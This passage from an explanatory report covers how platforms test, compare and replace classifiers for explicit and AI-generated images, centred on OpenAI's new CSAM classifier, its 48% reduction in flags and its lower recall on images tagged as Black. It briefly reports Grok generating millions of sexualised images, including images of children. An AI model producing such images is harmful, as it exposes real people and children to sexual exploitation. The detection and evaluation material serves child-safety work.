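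Platforms also have to choose what to sample. According to Wei and colleagues, Facebook samples content that people have seen. A sample weighted by views better shows how many people encounter explicit images, but it will contain few images that hardly anyone viewed, which could include a sexual deepfake that somebody sent to the victim's classmates.

### From test results to a decision

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of explicit photographs at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives made-up recalls on generated images and the decision each set of results supports.

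| Current threshold | Threshold set for a 1% false positive rate | After retraining, on unfamiliar generators | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | Not needed | No material drop | Keep the classifier |
| 75% | 89% | Not needed | Scores shifted, but separation is intact | Change the threshold |
| 75% | 76% | 88% | Retraining restores the lost separation | Retrain |
| 75% | 76% | 78% | Retraining doesn't restore it | Replace |

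Only the last row supports the fourth premise, that cheaper repairs aren't enough. Even then, the platform should replace the classifier only if it finds one that does better on the same test.

The third column has to come from generators that the platform left out of retraining. With five generators, it could retrain on images from three and test on the other two. If it tested on the same three, the classifier might do well by learning features specific to their images, then fail again when users moved to a new generator. Both images in a matched pair should also go in the same set, either training or test, because a classifier trained on a photograph is more likely to classify its near-copy correctly.

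Of the tools Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Moderation API looks most like the second row and *ShieldGemma 2* like one of the last two, but nobody can place either for certain without matching photographs. If a classifier did equally badly on photographs and AI-generated images, the test would show no drop, but the platform would still need a better classifier.

Whether a drop in performance is material depends on the consequences of each error. A 3-point drop might be trivial for a forum with a few explicit uploads a day but serious for a company that generates millions of images.

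### Running both classifiers before switching

If the test supports a new or retrained classifier, the platform can run it on live uploads alongside the old one, while still using only the old one's results to moderate images. Comparing them this way takes much less work than measuring the recall of each, because images that both flag or both pass don't affect the difference between them.

Suppose both classifiers flag the same 20,000 of the million uploads, the old one alone flags another 7,900, and the new one alone flags another 6,000. Reviewers check 500 images from each of the last two groups and find that 10% of those flagged only by the old classifier are explicit, compared with 30% of those flagged only by the new one. The new classifier thus catches about 1,800 explicit images that the old one misses, but misses about 790 that the old one catches, for a net gain of 1,010, give or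 take about 320. It also raises about 2,900 fewer false alarms. The platform needs 1,000 reviews to estimate these differences, but those reviews don't show how many explicit images both classifiers miss.

OpenAI compared its new classifier for child sexual abuse material with its existing tool on images users uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag an estimated 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Testing the new classifier alone could not have shown this reduction.

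The platform should test the classifier on photographs separately, since retraining on generated images can make it worse on them. It should also compare results across the groups of people shown in the images. Suppose a tenth of explicit images show people from one group, and the new classifier's recall for that group falls from 90% to 60% while recall for everyone else rises from 90% to 94%. Overall recall would still rise from 90% to 90.6%, so a platform that checked only the overall figure would miss the drop.

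Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal in OpenAI's new classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but they credit it for publishing the figures because other developers of such classifiers don't. A platform that rejected this classifier because of the gap could end up with one that has a larger, unmeasured gap.

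Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* similarly argues that companies widely use child-safety models in general with little documentation of where they fail. Until more developers publish where their models fail, buyers have to test for these failures themselves.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

One objection to this testing is that people are harmed while it goes on. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (190 a minute), including 23,000 of children. If a platform ran a six-week test during such an episode, it would get the results long after most of the harm was done.

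An untested replacement can fail the same victims as the current classifier, and a hurried switch to *ShieldGemma 2* might have done so. Even a replacement that is better on average can be worse for some of the people it should protect. The platform might also stop looking for the problem because it believes the replacement fixed it.

The objection is strongest against a slow test, but this one should take weeks rather than months. The platform could use 200 explicit and 1,000 acceptable images from each of five generators, plus 200 explicit and 1,000 acceptable photographs, for a total of 7,200 images. Two people could each label all of them in about 20 hours, though collecting them would probably take longer.

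While it waits, a platform can also keep using the old classifier and send any images that only the new one flags to human reviewers. If the reviewers are accurate, the platform will catch at least as many explicit images as before, even if the new classifier is poor. In the example above, reviewers would check 6,000 extra images per million uploads, which would take 50 hours at 30 seconds each, and would find about 1,800 more explicit images. Their reviews would also provide much of the evidence needed to choose between the two classifiers.

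A company running an image generator can't wait for reviewers, but it can temporarily block pictures that either the old or the new classifier flags. If the new classifier flags nearly everything, the company will find out within hours and can turn it off.

Interim measures like these are justified when the platform has direct evidence of serious harm, such as confirmed reports of sexual deepfakes that its classifier passed, and can easily reverse the measure. The platform doesn't need a precise estimate of recall before acting. If the harm comes from a particular feature, as seems to have happened with Grok, the platform can restrict that feature without testing the classifier.

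Letting an untested classifier remove posts or close accounts automatically is much harder to justify, because users may not get a lost post or account back when the platform reverses its decision. A general suspicion that old classifiers do badly on generated images is a good reason to start the test, but it isn't enough to justify automatic enforcement.

A platform that lowers its threshold as an interim measure should set a date to review the change and count false alarms until then. If the threshold stays low, the platform will keep removing acceptable pictures after the emergency has passed.

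## A replacement with published results: OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

A platform can't run the test described above on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. However, the most recent published comparison between a company's new classifier and its old one is OpenAI's, for CSAM. It offers a rare chance to see what a replacement achieved and how much of the improvement had to do with generated images.

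*What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (Safer by Thorn, 2026), from the product site of the child-safety organisation Thorn, points out that hash matching can't find a newly generated image. It works once somebody has identified the image and other users start sharing it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, keeps a separate list of hashes for AI-generated material, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

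For everything else, a platform needs a classifier. OpenAI tells developers that its general Moderation API is no substitute for a dedicated classifier. The API's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

### Training on real material or combining two other models

Tech Policy Press describes two ways to build such a classifier. One is to train it on CSAM that a body such as NCMEC or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation has verified. The other is to combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age, and flag an image if it seems to show both nudity and a minor. The second method needs no illegal images, which makes it available to far more companies.

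The combined method misses an image if either model misses it. If the nudity model catches 90% of abusive photographs and the age model recognises a minor in 85% of those, together they catch 76.5%. They will also tend to miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A classifier trained on verified material has a better chance of recognising these cases.

This method shares the weakness of other moderation classifiers on AI-generated images, because its nudity model is an ordinary safety classifier. If that model's recall fell to 75% on generated images, the combined recall would fall to about 64%, even if the age model worked as well as before. But the developer could repair the nudity model by training it on lawful images of adults, including generated ones. A developer that trains directly on CSAM can't add new examples without going back to an organisation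 that is legally allowed to hold them.

Errors in judging age are harder to fix. A generated figure has no real age, so the model can only estimate how old it looks. On a site for adult content, the model detects nudity in nearly every picture, so whether it flags a picture depends almost entirely on the age estimate. An error of a few years could then flag many lawful pictures of 19-year-olds.

Developers can limit how much illegal material they handle. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a classifier that Hive offers with Thorn, the software turns each uploaded file into embeddings, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embeddings. A developer that could lawfully keep embeddings from verified cases could use them to retrain a classifier's final layer without holding the pictures. Switching to a better encoder would still require the pictures, because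 the new encoder would have to compute its own embeddings from them.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released its classifier on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which also covers resources for developers and support for police investigators. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier, and the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, as Rodriguez and colleagues explain. This access let OpenAI use the direct method, which few other companies could copy without a similar partner.

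Separately from its main signal, the classifier gives a specific signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other broadly available classifier does. The classifier is free, but organisations must apply to use it. They must also have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source safety tools, worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into Coop, ROOST's review software.

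### What 48% fewer flags means

OpenAI estimates 48% fewer flags for about the same number of abusive images. Newsroom America reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which is the same result stated another way. If the number of abusive images stays the same and the number of flags falls by 48%, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92.

False alarms fell by more than 48%, but how much more depends on the old tool's precision. The table assumes that the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one flags 520, and both find the same number of abusive images.

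| Old tool's precision | Abusive images found by each | False alarms, old tool | False alarms, new tool | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 420 | 53% |
| 30% | 300 | 700 | 220 | 69% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 20 | 96% |

Fewer false alarms matter because reviewers spend less time on harmless pictures and fewer innocent users come under suspicion of a serious crime. But the usual complaint about old classifiers is that they miss generated images. This result isn't evidence that the new one misses fewer, because the comparison doesn't include abusive images that both tools passed.

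The saving might also differ on other services. AiSeek's news summary *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) gives this caution and describes the images as uploads to ChatGPT. One reason is that abusive images are much rarer on some services, where precision will be lower even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. ROOST says that OpenAI's model card, which describes how the classifier works and performs, explains why precision on real traffic can differ so much from precision on a test set.

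### Results from three companies

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports a figure from each. The figures can't be compared because each measures something different.

Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure measures precision for those flags only. The other 28% may not all have been harmless, since some could have been copies of known material or images that reviewers couldn't settle. The figure also doesn't measure what share of abusive images received a high-confidence flag. If 40 out of 100 did, fal would have to review the lower-confidence flags to find the others, and precision there would probably be lower.

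At invideo AI, which offers a tool for making videos, 25% of flagged cases led to a ban. The ban rate depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. A user might lose an account over lawful adult material that breaks those rules, or keep it while the company investigates. The gap between 72% and 25% therefore doesn't mean the classifier was three times as accurate at fal.

SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall is encouraging because older nudity classifiers did badly on this kind of image in *UnsafeBench*. However, a classifier that flagged every drawing would score 100%, so the result is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. People may also have made some of the drawings without AI, and there is no comparable figure for OpenAI's earlier tool. If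 the test had 50 cases, true recall could be from about 79% to 96%.

OpenAI announced all three results, and it has a reason to highlight good ones. They are still useful as early reports from services other than ChatGPT. A platform considering the classifier would learn most from running a test like fal's on its own uploads at several confidence levels.

### Why investigators want to know if AI made an image

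An abusive image that nobody has seen before may show a child who is still in danger, so investigators give new material a lot of attention. Generated images can slow them down by adding many new files that don't lead to such a child. Safer by Thorn says that generated material is still a small share of all CSAM but is growing quickly. Thorn sells detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the difficulty follows from how investigators choose what to look at first.

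Suppose investigators receive 1,000 new images, of which 100 are photographs of real abuse and 900 are generated pictures of invented children. An origin signal marks 90% of the generated pictures as AI-made and wrongly marks 5% of the photographs. If investigators start with the unmarked images, they will find 95 of the 100 photographs after looking at 185 files.

The other five photographs are at the back of the queue, among 810 generated pictures. If investigators never looked at the marked images, they would miss whoever appears in those five. The signal is much safer for ordering files than for closing them.

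A real child may have been harmed even when a detector correctly labels an image "AI-made". Safer by Thorn distinguishes among wholly invented figures, altered innocent photographs, pictures that use an identifiable child's likeness, and new images made from recordings of past abuse. The last kind could be a lead to an unidentified victim. A single AI-origin score can't separate these cases, and synthetic-image detectors do worst on photographs that AI has only partly changed.

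An image's origin matters much less for a platform's first decision, because the platform should send suspected CSAM to trained reviewers whether or not it seems AI-generated. The platform can use OpenAI's main signal to decide what to review and the origin signal to decide how urgently to review it.

### Lower recall for images tagged as Black

The model card breaks down the classifier's performance by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal's recall is about 61.3% for images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At those rates, it would miss about 39 of every 100 abusive images in the first group and 10 to 16 in the others, so the miss rate is 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black.

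Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They expect OpenAI to demonstrate an improvement. They also think it reasonable to assume that other classifiers in this field have similar biases, because researchers have found disparities in text moderation and image filtering. A buyer can sensibly start from that assumption, but those disparities don't show that any particular competitor has a gap this large. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently.

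The gap may come from too few examples in the training data or from poorer-quality images. Age could also contribute if more of the images tagged as Black showed very young children, since ROOST says the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children. Comparing recall within each age group would test this. The racial categories also complicate the comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US categories don't measure physical appearance, so one tag can cover people with very different skin tones.

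A lower threshold might catch more of these images, but applying it to every upload would bring back some of the false alarms the new classifier removed. Applying it only to images of Black children would require another model to estimate race, and that model would also make errors. If no threshold works, OpenAI would probably need more varied training images, which it depends on outside organisations to provide.

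Publishing the gap may help to close it. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research suggesting that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. They also praise OpenAI, but one of the five, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner. That connection affects how much weight to give the praise more than it affects the evidence of a gap, because the recall figures come from OpenAI and are unfavorable to it.

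### What the results show about generated images

According to ROOST, the model card documents performance on both photographic and AI-generated material. A buyer needs that breakdown to check whether the new classifier does worse on generated images. Judging whether OpenAI needed a replacement because of such images would also require the old tool's results on the same two groups, but the announced comparison is a single figure for all uploads.

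Finding "roughly the same number" of abusive images with both tools doesn't show that the old one handled generated images well, because a large improvement on a rare kind of image hardly changes the total. Suppose 1,000 abusive uploads include 50 generated ones, and both tools catch 80% of the 950 photographs. If recall on the generated images rose from 50% with the old tool to 90% with the new one, the total found would rise only from 785 to 805, or by 2.5%. OpenAI could reasonably describe those totals as about the same, and the same would be true if recall on generated images hadn't changed.

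The cause of the reduction in flags is also uncertain. It could be NCMEC's data, a better design, a different threshold or some combination. Raising the old tool's threshold might have produced much of the reduction. Suppose that tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, and only four of those 200 were among the 480 flagged images with the lowest scores. Raising the threshold to drop those 480 would leave 520 flags and 196 abusive images, which is close to the announced result. If the 480 had included 60 abusive images, a higher threshold would have lost too many of them, and the improvement would have come from the new classifier.

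OpenAI's card has sections on architecture, data and training, but a description of the finished classifier can't by itself separate their effects. OpenAI would have to change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Old tool at its current threshold and at a higher one | Effect of the threshold |
| Old design before and after training on the new data | Effect of the data |
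| Old and new designs, both trained on the new data | Effect of the design |

The second of these may not have been possible. In an account of its child-safety work, OpenAI says that it runs a Thorn classifier on uploads to find potentially new CSAM. That may be the existing tool in the comparison, although the announcement, as reported, doesn't name the tool. A company that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it, so OpenAI may have had to build its own to use data from NCMEC. That would be a good reason to replace a classifier, but it concerns who controls the model and would apply even if AI-generated images didn't exist.

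OpenAI's results therefore support the fifth premise, that a new detector can be worth its costs, better than the third or fourth. The new classifier seems to save a lot of review work. It is still unclear whether the old one did worse on generated images, and whether a cheaper repair would have saved as much work.

### Comparing it with Thorn's and Google's classifiers

A platform choosing a classifier would want the same figures for the alternatives. In April, Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Of the classifiers that platforms had disclosed using, the overwhelming majority were Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API. The article attributes the lack of documentation partly to this concentration, because developers have little incentive to publish their error rates when they have few competitors and their customers can't easily leave.

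Differences between the tools also complicate a comparison. Google's classifier gives each file a priority for review, so testers would have to choose the priority at which a platform acts before they could calculate recall. Thorn's and Google's tools both handle video, but OpenAI's card lists video as untested. A platform that receives mostly video therefore has no published basis for switching to OpenAI's classifier.

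Tech Policy Press proposes closed evaluation servers to avoid the legal problem. A trusted organisation such as NCMEC would keep a verified test set, and developers would submit their models without seeing the images. The organisation would return results broken down by content type, demographic group and whether AI had made the image. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent testing, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

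Such a server could be used to answer the questions that the 48% figure leaves open. Suppose it ran OpenAI's old and new tools at the same false positive rate, and the old tool's recall was 85% on photographs and 65% on generated images, while the new tool's was 86% and 84%. That would be strong evidence that the replacement had fixed a weakness on generated images. If the old tool instead scored 85% on both, the case for the new one would rest on fewer false alarms. The server would also need harmless images, including lawful pictures of young adults. It should limit how often developers can submit a model, since repeated attempts would let them tune it to the test.

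Publishing any of this could help offenders learn what a classifier misses. Tech Policy Press argues that people who want to evade detection will look for weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. This argument is persuasive for broad figures such as recall by origin or race, which help a platform decide what to send to reviewers but give offenders little practical guidance. It is weaker for detailed examples of missed images, which a testing body could share privately with the developer.

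A platform should also be careful about judging a new classifier by the number of reports the platform sends to NCMEC. ROOST notes that reports can rise because more organisations have adopted detection tools, even if the amount of abusive material hasn't changed. A rise after a platform switches classifiers could come from better recall, more uploads or a lower threshold. The platform would have to run both classifiers on the same uploads to find out which.
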